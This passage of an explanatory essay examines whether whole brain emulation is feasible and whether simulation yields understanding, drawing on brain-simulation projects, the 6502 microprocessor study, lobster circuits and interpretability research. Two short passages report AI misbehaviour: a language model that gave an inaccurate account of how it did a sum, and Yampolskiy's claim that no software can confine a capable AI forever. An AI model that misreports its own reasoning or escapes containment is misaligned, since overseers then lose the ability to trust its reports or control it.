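As an example, assume 20 FLOP per millisecond for a point neuron, 1,000 for each compartment, and 10 for each update of a synapse. For a human brain with 86 billion neurons and 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, running in real time takes:

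Point neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 20 × 1,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Five-compartment neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 1,000 × 1,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Synapses, event-driven: 2 × 10¹⁴ × 4 × 10 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Synapses, every 0.1 ms: 2 × 10¹⁴ × 10,000 × 10 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A mouse brain has 70 million neurons. If its synapses are as dense everywhere as in the mapped cubic millimetre of cortex, it has about 2.4 × 10¹¹ of them. The totals are then:

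| Model | Mouse (FLOP per second) | Human (FLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point neurons, event-driven synapses | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Five-compartment neurons, event-driven synapses | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Either kind of neuron, all synapses updated every 0.1 ms | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain simulation would need around 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is between the two event-driven figures. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed the human versions would need between 10 and 20,000 of these chips. xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000.

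These models leave out neuromodulators, glia and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. Nobody knows how much of that detail an emulation needs, so published estimates of the computing power required differ widely. The 2008 roadmap's figures for a human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second, and nearly all of that difference comes from the level of detail chosen. Sandberg and Bostrom put a network of spiking neurons at about 10¹⁸, a model with ion channels at 10²², and one that also tracks the chemistry inside each compartment at 10²⁵.

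Participants in their workshop expected one of those three levels to be sufficient, but the computing requirements span a ten-million-fold range. Today's largest supercomputers reach the bottom of that range. All the world's AI chips together, at about 9 × 10²² operations per second, could in principle simulate the ion channels but would be about a hundred times too slow for the chemistry.

### Why memory matters more than speed

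A simulation also has to store the state of every synapse. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or one to two terabytes altogether. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip could do the event-driven calculations fast enough, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to eight chips.

The mismatch between memory and arithmetic needs is worse for a human brain. An online essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, allows 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, or about two petabytes in total. Storing that would take roughly 27,000 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, although ten of them could do the arithmetic for event-driven point neurons.

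Moving the data also takes time. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If synapses fill that memory and the program updates all of them every 0.1 milliseconds, the simulation will run at least 240 times slower than a real brain, however quickly the chip can calculate. AI programs partly avoid this problem by using each number they fetch in many calculations, but in a brain simulation each synapse has its own strength, which the program typically uses only once per update.

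The links between chips also limit simulations. At four spikes per second each, 86 billion neurons produce 340 billion spikes every second, and each spike may have to reach thousands of neurons on other chips within about a millisecond. Studies in 2014 and 2020 found that these links and memory speed were the main bottlenecks.

Every two years, peak computing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also fallen behind. The American supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

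Some chips keep memory next to the processors and do work only when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point, a machine made of such chips, can hold 1.15 billion neurons, 16 times as many as a mouse has. But it has room for only 128 billion synapses, about half the estimate for a mouse brain. Working only when spikes arrive also suits Hodgkin–Huxley neurons poorly, because their voltages change continuously, and it saves less work when many neurons are firing.

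### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, prioritized detail over size. Its best-known model, published in 2015, represents about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Each neuron has many compartments and a realistic branching shape. Nolte and colleagues later used the model to study chaos.

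Nobody had mapped the wiring of that tissue, so the team inferred it. Their program placed copies of measured neurons in a virtual block of cortex, found where the branches of two cells came close enough to touch, and removed most of these contacts so that the number left matched measurements. The model reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments that the team had not used to tune it. It also switched between synchronised and irregular firing when the simulated calcium level changed.

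By 2024 the model had grown to 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, representing 36 cubic millimetres of cortex. Its spontaneous activity resembled recordings from living animals, and its neurons responded to simulated whisker touch with realistic timing. However, the modelled region doesn't mainly process input from the whiskers, and the team filled gaps in its data with measurements from mice, adult rats and other regions of cortex.

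The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has objected that the method produces only statistically realistic "possible connectomes". As with the worm model BAAIWorm, a match with recordings can't show that any of them is correct.

A model from the Allen Institute in Seattle suggests that comparing a simulation carefully with one real circuit can be more useful than making it larger. The model, published in 2020, has 52,000 detailed neurons from the mouse visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. Its wiring is also statistical, but the team could show it any film and compare its neurons' firing with recordings from mice. By altering the circuit, they made predictions about how the cortex is wired, and independent experiments confirmed some of them. In 2023 another group found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the cortical layers, and corrected this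 by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other regions.

Markram also led the early years of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023 at a total cost of about €600 million. Banks, in *Mapping the Impossible*, ranks it among the most ambitious digital neuroscience projects in history. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and its management. The project then changed its leadership and shifted its focus from simulating a whole human brain to brain atlases, shared software and new kinds of chips.

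The project never produced a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a human brain. One of its most practical results is a far less detailed model, in which a few equations describe each brain region. Researchers build the model from MRI scans of a person with epilepsy and use it to estimate where seizures start, so that surgeons can decide what to remove. French hospitals began a trial of this method in 2019.

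### The largest runs

The cerebellum has more neurons than any other part of the human brain, and its circuitry is unusually regular. In 2021, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues published a simulation of it with 68 billion point neurons, which ran on Japan's K computer 578 times slower than real time. The team tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and the firing rates of the main output cells stayed within the range seen in animals.

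Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics chips. They divided the brain into blocks three millimetres wide and used MRI to estimate how many neurons each block contains and which blocks connect. The program then created individual point neurons and synapses at random to fit those estimates. To set synapse strengths, the team first tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons until its simulated blood-oxygen signal matched a functional MRI scan.

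The full model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired. While it processed the same images as a volunteer, its signal correlated with the volunteer's brain scan at above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and at 0.75 across the cortex, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the team had tuned the model on scans from this task. The team also trained the model to predict how people rated the emotional content of images, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.655. If the team used the standard test, the reported p-value of 0.006 implies only about 16 data points.

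In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers, including Yamazaki, presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has nine million neurons in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Each neuron has a branching shape with many compartments, unlike those in the cerebellum and Fudan models. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulation as showing the cortex at rest. Simulating one second took about 32 seconds, according to Liarokapis (2025) in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

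Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even if the team used only a tenth of the machine, it could perform over 100 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. By the method above, a neuron with 200 compartments needs only about 200 million, so the computer probably spent most of its time moving data and coordinating processors. In a news release quoted by GeekWire, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the run "a technical milestone" and said that much larger models were achievable.

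Work has since moved to exascale computers, which can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. In late 2025, researchers at Jülich in Germany reported that their software could handle a network the size of the human cerebral cortex on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine. The network would have about 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses. JUPITER's roughly 24,000 graphics chips have about 2.3 petabytes of fast memory, or 23 bytes per synapse, which leaves little room for more detail.

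| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Where the wiring came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 1,200 | Overlap between neurons' branches, then pruning |
| Blue Brain, 2024 | 4.2 million | 3,400 | Overlap between neurons' branches, then pruning |
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 79 | Probabilities based on anatomical studies |
| Human brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 560 | MRI between blocks, random within them |
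| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 2,900 | Maps of links between regions, plus statistics |
| Human cortex, JUPITER | 20 billion | 5,000 | Statistical rules |

All of these simulations used statistical wiring. The fly model is much smaller, but it is the only brain-wide model here with measured connections between individual neurons.

### Why 86 billion neurons are not a copy of anyone

The Fudan model uses scans of a living person, but they contain very little of what makes that person's brain different from others. A block three millimetres wide holds about two million neurons on average. For each block, the scans give an estimate of the number of neurons, a slowly changing signal averaged over all of them, and a rough measure of which other blocks they connect to, but they don't show individual synapses.

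If the team ran its program again with different random numbers, it would get a different set of 47.8 trillion synapses that fitted the scan equally well. If memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, neither version would contain the volunteer's memories. The network also has fewer than half as many synapses as the lowest commonly cited estimate for a human brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues call such runs feasibility studies. On their seven scales, the Fudan model covers the whole brain, but its point neurons and statistical wiring get only intermediate grades. A bigger computer would allow more synapses, but researchers would still have to guess their positions.

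### Models that learn from recordings

Other researchers train neural networks to predict brain activity without modeling the brain's wiring. A team led by Andreas Tolias, now at Stanford, published the best-known example in 2025. They showed films to mice and recorded about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex, for 900 minutes in total.

One part of their model uses the position of the pupil to estimate what reaches the mouse's eye, and another tracks the mouse's running and other behaviour. A shared core, trained on eight mice, turns their output into general features of the scene. A final part uses those features to predict each neuron's activity. For a new mouse, the researchers kept the core and retrained only the parts around it, which gave better predictions than training a separate model on that mouse alone.

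The model predicts how the recorded neurons will respond to films and images it was not trained on. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares the model to a flight simulator, because scientists can try thousands of images on it before choosing a few for a real mouse. The model could also predict the neurons' types and connections, and the researchers checked these predictions against an electron-microscope map of the same tissue.

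But the connections inside the core don't correspond to synapses, so the model is a simulation, not an emulation, and removing one of the core's units is not equivalent to silencing a neuron. The model also covers only vision, and its training data come from calcium imaging, which mostly misses the timing of single spikes.

Companies and universities are now scaling up this approach. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes networks of about a billion parameters that Tolias's group trains on neural activity, images and behaviour. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presents a model, released in March 2026, that predicts how human brains respond to complex stimuli.

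Such models are becoming more common, but researchers disagree about their value. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in them. It covers a published debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether that requires modelling the body. The statistical shortcuts that models found in the simulated zebrafish give some reason to doubt that predicting brain activity helps to explain it.

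The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced on 2 November 2026, will collect much more human data. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to record 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people over five years, or roughly 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project. The article notes doubts about whether it is feasible and how useful it will be to science.

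Participants will watch, remember and describe scenes, first in a powerful MRI scanner and then while wearing magnetic sensors. The scanner can locate activity to within about a millimetre, and the sensors track it millisecond by millisecond. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the team will test its model on conditions left out of the training and on other groups' data, and compare it with simpler methods. It also proposes that a model required to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour could become more detailed than either recording, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

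That last idea is the most doubtful. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contained about 16,000 neurons, and vast numbers of different firing patterns in those neurons would produce the same total signal. The model might learn which patterns are typical, but only recordings from electrodes inside the brain could show whether the pattern it inferred was correct.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a "digital twin". In a 2026 review described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues say a twin has to represent one particular person and keep up with changes in that person's brain. Under this definition, a model trained on data from 100 people isn't a twin of any of them until someone adapts it to an individual.

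The review proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which ranks a model by how finely, completely and often researchers can measure the brain it copies, instead of by its number of neurons. Jianfeng Feng, who worked on both the review and the Fudan model, says current models can reproduce selected features of an individual's brain and that the next challenge is to keep updating them.

In the meantime, the reviewers suggest combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types, and MRI of the person's whole brain. But electron microscopy requires removing the tissue, so for a living person most of the fine detail would have to come from other people's brains. Only the MRI data could be updated regularly, and they can't show which synapses have changed.

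## Whether a perfect simulation would explain thought and life

With a complete scan of a brain and a powerful enough computer, researchers might build an emulation that talks, remembers and solves problems as the original person did, yet still have little idea how it does these things. The claim that simulation brings understanding therefore requires a separate argument.

Sandberg and Bostrom see an advantage for emulation in being able to copy a brain without understanding it. In their view, an emulation mainly needs a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. They give the example of neurons firing in rhythm, which may help the brain combine separate features into one perception. If so, an accurate emulation will produce the rhythm whether or not its makers know the theory.

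Critics answer that without a theory, nobody can decide which details to include, find errors or make good use of the result. The point about details doesn't apply to a simulation that includes every atom, but the other two do. If a simulated brain had a seizure after ten seconds, the cause might be an error in the force field or the scan, or the person scanned might have epilepsy.

Researchers who build coarser models have already argued publicly about which details to include. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) notes that Markram, who led Blue Brain, and Dharmendra Modha, who led a rival project at IBM, disagreed about how detailed a valid brain simulation has to be. In 2009, Modha's team announced a simulation with as many neurons as a cat's cortex, and Markram called it a hoax because its neurons were so simple. No existing theory of the cortex could settle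 the dispute. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain mapping at MIT, says there is still no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires some understanding of function, both to decide which data to collect and to test the result. They describe understanding as a compressed picture of a system's important features in the experimenter's mind. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) similarly defines reverse engineering as a summary that is both faithful and compact. A perfect simulation of every atom would be faithful but far too detailed to meet that definition.

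### A microprocessor studied like a brain

A computer chip is a useful test of whether complete data lead to understanding, because engineers already know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's game console.

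A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon, and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The group used this map to build a simulation that could run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each and treated a transistor switching on as if it were a neuron's spike.

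Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small storage units called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the methods would produce this description.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
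| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups with different roles, such as holding data or controlling registers | How the groups work together to run a program |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped one | What any of these transistors does |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong link to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
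| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | What causes the coordination |
| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as the decoder's effect on the status bits | Some influences between the registers and the accumulator, which holds results |
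| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | Almost everything about how it processes information |

In the disabling experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Some transistors mattered to only one game because they perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that this game needed while starting up and the others didn't. This experiment is the easiest to misread, since someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

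Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the test was narrow. The chip was mostly loading the games, and nobody was playing them. They already had all the data but lacked a good hypothesis. They would have learned more if they had controlled which instruction the chip was executing, or if they had known that processors contain adders and had looked for one.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A chip runs any program on the same fixed hardware, while a brain's wiring changes as it learns. Brains also have back-up circuits that take over when others fail. These differences are real, but the back-up circuits make a brain harder to study by disabling its parts.

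Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, objects in Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't show that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools, would also fail. He agrees that data aren't enough, and compares neuroscience to astronomy when people had catalogued the planets' movements but didn't yet know about gravity. A commentary from Stanford, *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, an engineer's description of the brain may not exist.

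The chip also partly supports Sandberg and Bostrom. Visual6502's simulation ran the games correctly using only the wiring and the known behaviour of a transistor, without a theory of how *Donkey Kong* works. But transistors are all alike and behave predictably, which makes them much easier to copy than neurons.

### A radio that biologists can't fix

Jonas and Kording took their idea from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), an essay about cell biology. Lazebnik imagines biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a complex cell signalling pathway. They buy many working radios, classify the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher discovers that the music depends on a long metal object, and another discovers that it depends on a graphite one. Their followers argue about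 which is more important until somebody finds the switch that selects between them.

This approach can repair a radio in which one part has burned out. It fails if several adjustable parts are slightly out of tune, because each looks normal and has the right connections. Lazebnik points out that living cells are full of adjustable parts. An engineer could fix the radio using a circuit diagram, which gives the value of every component in a standard notation and so allows calculations. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt something similar, and whole-cell models such as the one for JCVI-syn3A now come fairly close.

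Understanding a device from its circuit diagram also requires knowing what its parts do. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, says that an engineer who has drawn a radio's circuit has understood how it works. That engineer already knows what an amplifier is and can recognise one. Jonas and Kording's methods started from a perfect diagram but used no such knowledge.

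Other biologists object that nobody designed a cell. In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, Kamoun (2017) imagines aliens who understand every electrical signal in a phone but can't explain why its keyboard starts with the letters QWERTY. To find out, they would have to compare the keyboard with others and discover typewriters. Much of biology is similarly left over from earlier stages of evolution, and a simulation of one organism contains no record of why the organism is built that way.

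Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, makes a related point about circuits that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell produced by artificial evolution. The circuits were supposed to oscillate, and some did so by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit alone would have left out those signals and shown no oscillation. Simplifying a brain could likewise leave out something that evolution happened to use.

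### Half a million circuits with the same rhythm

Matching a system's behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal how it works. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small group of neurons that moves part of a lobster's stomach. The neurons fire in a repeating sequence of three bursts, called the pyloric rhythm.

Prinz and colleagues simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Four synapses could have any of five strengths, and the three that led to the third neuron could have any of six. They simulated every combination:

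5² × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

Of these, 4,047,375, or 20%, produced the three bursts in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. It covered 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 were within the normal range.

These circuits had little else in common. Every combination of the three neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh almost always had to be weak. Two of the circuits produced nearly identical rhythms even though the ion channels and synapses that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold in strength between them.

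The percentages depend on which strengths the team decided to try, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show how real circuits vary. Experiments on real lobsters and crabs, however, have found severalfold differences between animals in the ion currents of the same neuron. Newer simulations give a similar result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of models with nearly the same rhythm in which seven of the 15 adjustable numbers covered more than 94% of their allowed range.

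A modeller who tunes a circuit until its output looks right may have found any of a very large number of solutions. The same problem affects the worm model BAAIWorm and brain models adjusted to fit scans. Two such models can predict the same normal behaviour but different effects when a drug blocks an ion channel. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to respond correctly to neuromodulators might rule out many of the candidates.

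The result is partly encouraging for emulation, because it suggests that a circuit can work without an exact value for every synapse. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), which uses a modified version of the same model, found that changes to synapses disrupt the rhythm less than changes to the neurons' own ion channels do. This is a difficulty for brain mapping, which shows synapses much better than channels.

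The values also have to work together. A strong current in one place may compensate for a weak one elsewhere, so a model built from values averaged across many working circuits may not work. Filling the gaps in a brain scan with typical values from other brains could cause the same problem.

### The argument from levels

Some physicists think that understanding a system's parts is never enough to understand the whole. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts that our minds and bodies obey the same basic laws as all other matter, but denies that we can therefore work out everything else from those laws. In his view, "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and understanding them takes research as fundamental as particle physics.

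One of his examples is handedness. The laws that govern atoms are almost the same for left and right, and a small molecule such as ammonia constantly flips between its two mirror-image forms. A sugar molecule is too large to flip, so it stays in the form it started in, and living things make nearly all their sugars in the same form. The basic laws allow this but don't specify which form life will use.

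In 2000, the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines strengthened the argument with cases in which the details hardly matter. If a thin layer of electrons is very cold and in a strong magnetic field, one kind of electrical resistance takes the values

R = h / (ne²)

where h is Planck's constant, e is the charge of an electron and, in the simplest case, n is a whole number. Measurements match this formula to about one part in a billion, even in samples full of impurities. Laughlin and Pines argue that nobody could have deduced it from the equations for individual particles, and that it would still hold if those equations were different.

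A perfect simulation of one sample would give the right resistance, but it wouldn't show the most important fact about the effect, which is that a dirtier sample, or one made of another material, would give exactly the same value. Similarly, natural selection works on anything that copies itself with inherited differences, whatever its chemistry. Darwin discovered it without knowing about genes, and a list of every atom in a forest wouldn't have helped him.

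The neuroscientist David Marr divided explanations of the brain into three levels, which Jonas and Kording also use: the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the method. A shop's till, for example, solves the problem of adding prices. Its method might be to add the digits in each column and carry any tens to the next, and its machinery might be gears or transistors. An atomic simulation of the till describes the machinery completely, but a person still has to recognise that certain gear positions stand for numbers.

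Reductionists reply that none of this shows the basic laws are incomplete. The philosopher Margaret Morrison contrasts Anderson with the physicist Steven Weinberg, who expected a fairly small number of laws to account for whole systems as well as their parts. On this view, higher-level laws are true because of lower-level ones, and are hard to derive because our ability to calculate is limited. Superconductivity, for example, was discovered in 1911 and seemed mysterious until 1957, when theorists explained it by how electrons interact with vibrating atoms.

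Both sides can cite that example. The explanation did come from electrons and atoms, but finding it took physicists three decades and many experiments, even though they had known the necessary equations since 1926. The reductionist reply gives good reason to think that an accurate atomic simulation of a brain would really think, remember and perceive, if thought depends only on what the brain does, but much less reason to expect that anyone watching the simulation would understand how it did so.

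### Trained neural networks

Artificial neural networks show that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it. The makers of a language model know every number in it, can record all its activity without error, and can rerun it as often as they like, but people do not yet understand language models.

They do understand some small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer network adds two numbers and finds the remainder after dividing by 113. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and then in effect uses a formula from school trigonometry:

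cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Adding angles works because they wrap around a circle, just as remainders start again after 112. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by showing that the network performed badly without the parts of the calculation the explanation relied on, but still worked without the rest. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that slightly different networks learn another method for the same task, much as different lobster circuits produce the same rhythm.

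Explanations of large models are far less complete. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity in one of its language models, many of which corresponded to recognisable ideas. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The next year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues there traced some of the steps between a question and its answer. When writing a rhyming poem, the model they studied sometimes chose the rhyme before it started the line. When adding two numbers, it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

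The team reported that this method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it explained only part of what the model did. By late 2026, researchers could explain many particular behaviours and change some of them deliberately, but nobody had a full account of how any large language model works. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares this situation with the microprocessor study and argues that researchers lack a theory of which structures do what. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, about 50 million for every transistor in the MOS 6502.

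This is fairly strong evidence that perfect access doesn't bring understanding quickly. It is weaker evidence about the long run, since serious work on large networks is only about a decade old. The successes also offer some support for the opposing view, because researchers made their discoveries by changing a running network and watching the result, and a brain emulation would let neuroscientists do the same.

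### Experiments on a simulated brain

Sandberg and Bostrom call an emulation an "ideal test bed" for neuroscience. A living brain is never in exactly the same state twice, so experimenters must repeat a test many times and average the results. An emulation can restart from a saved state with the same random numbers, so any difference in outcome must come from the experimenter's change. Researchers could silence any neuron, restore it a moment later and try another, without risk to a patient. If the emulation were conscious, however, the experiments might harm it.

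In 2004, simulation let Prinz and colleagues test 20 million circuits, more than anyone could have built and tested in living tissue. The simulations took a cluster of ordinary computers several months.

But even with unlimited access, researchers couldn't try everything. A human brain has about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs of neurons. Silencing each pair in turn, at a thousand experiments per second, would take more than 100 billion years, and many functions probably depend on larger groups. Researchers would still need ideas about which experiments to run.

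An advanced AI system could probably produce and test such ideas much faster than people can. It might also understand a brain through a summary too long for any person to remember. This is the most plausible version of the claim that simulation would lead machines to understand thought. But the understanding would come from research on the simulation, and how quickly it came would depend on how good the machine was at science.

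### How much understanding is enough

Predicting a drug's effect may require very little theory. Researchers could run an emulation with and without the drug and compare the results, as drug companies already do with simulated heart cells. The emulation would have to include the channels or receptors the drug acts on, so a model made of point neurons wouldn't work. The lobster study suggests that if many versions of a model fit a patient's data equally well, researchers should test the drug on a wide sample of them and trust the prediction only if most give similar results.

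Finding a new drug is harder than testing one. Lazebnik's burnt-out component is like a disease caused by a single faulty protein, and researchers could find that protein by trying one change after another. If an illness comes from many slightly mistuned parts, the number of combinations grows too quickly to try them all.

Jonas and Kording suggest that scientists understand a brain region when they can describe its inputs, outputs and the relation between them well enough to replace it with an artificial part. In 2011, Theodore Berger and colleagues did something like this in rats. They built a model that predicted the output of one part of the hippocampus from the signals entering it. When a drug disrupted the region, electrical stimulation in the predicted pattern improved the rats' performance on a simple memory task. The researchers could build the model without knowing how the signals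 represented what the rats remembered.

That was enough to help a rat remember which lever it had pressed. To restore a person's lost memory, doctors would need to know which synapses had stored it, what state they had been in, and which other memories depended on them. An emulation made before the damage would contain this information, but somebody would have to find it. One crude method would be to alter groups of synapses in a copy and ask the copy what it still remembered.

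A new organism is a different problem because there is no original to scan. Small changes don't need much theory. Kamoun argues that biologists can edit genomes the way programmers write phone apps, without understanding all the hardware, especially if they compare related species to see which variations have already evolved. Researchers made JCVI-syn3A, for example, by cutting down a natural bacterium's genome through experiment, without knowing what many of the remaining genes do.

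Someone designing an organism from scratch would have no such starting point. A genome as long as JCVI-syn3A's has about 10³²⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and even a perfect simulator could only test the designs it was given. A program could improve those designs by trial and error, as evolution does, but it would have to start with one that already worked a little. The further a design departed from known life, the more its makers would need a theory of what makes a cell work.

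## Whether simulating something gives the power to change it

Someone who runs a simulation can change anything in it. They can double the strength of gravity by editing one number, or bring a dead cell back to life by reloading a saved file. These changes affect only the simulation. The last step of the claim assumes that people or machines could use what they learn from a simulation to make similar changes in the real world.

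How plausible the claim is depends on what "reprogram reality" means. It could mean redesigning living things, which biologists already do to some extent, or rearranging any kind of matter at will. It could also mean changing the laws of physics, perhaps by escaping them if the universe is a computer simulation.

### Hacking a simulated universe

In *Hacking the Simulation*, Yampolskiy (2022), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, asks whether we could escape if we lived in a simulation, without arguing that we do. He concludes that we probably could, at least with the help of a superintelligent AI. In his view, research on confining AI systems shows that no software can contain a capable enough AI forever, and people in a simulated universe would be in the same position as that AI. They might find a glitch, use it to learn about the world outside, and eventually obtain the universe's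 source code.

The comparison is loose because an AI system in a laboratory has learned from human writing and can communicate with its makers, whereas we know nothing about the supposed simulators or their computers. Yampolskiy points out that most software has bugs, but nobody has found anything in nature that is clearly a bug. He also grants that we are probably much less likely to discover a way out than to be in a simulation. Simulating a brain atom by atom wouldn't help us find one, because programmers would build the simulation from the known laws of physics, so it couldn't reveal an exception to them.

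### What the laws of physics allow

The best general argument that people could rearrange matter at will comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that if physical law permits something, only a lack of knowledge can make it technologically impossible. A sick person, for example, is a physical object, and no law forbids turning that object into the same person in good health. Every disease must therefore have a possible cure, except brain damage that has destroyed the information that made up the patient's personality.

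Deutsch (2012) gives the reasoning more exactly in *Constructor Theory*. He defines a constructor as anything that can cause a change and remain able to cause it again, such as a factory or a catalyst. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it. Suppose some obstacle would always prevent a possible task, whatever anyone learned. The statement that this obstacle can never be overcome would then be a law of nature forbidding the task, which contradicts the assumption that it is possible. Any real obstacle to a possible task must therefore be a lack of knowledge or resources.

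The argument is hard to fault, partly because its conclusion follows almost directly from how Deutsch defines "possible". But it doesn't show which tasks are possible or how long they will take. Deutsch accepts that physics may forbid curing a disease within a given time and with the resources available. Simulating a brain atom by atom is a good example of how little follows from the principle in practice. No known law forbids it, but simulating one second would take minutes of the Sun's entire output, even on very efficient hardware.

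*Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) distinguishes between processes that the laws of motion permit and tasks that are possible. The laws permit a process if it would happen by itself from some starting state. The pieces of a broken cup, for example, would jump back together if every atom were moving in exactly the right way. A task is possible only if something could produce the result reliably. An atomic simulation shows what follows from a given starting state, but not how to build a machine that could produce that state.

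### Drexler and Smalley

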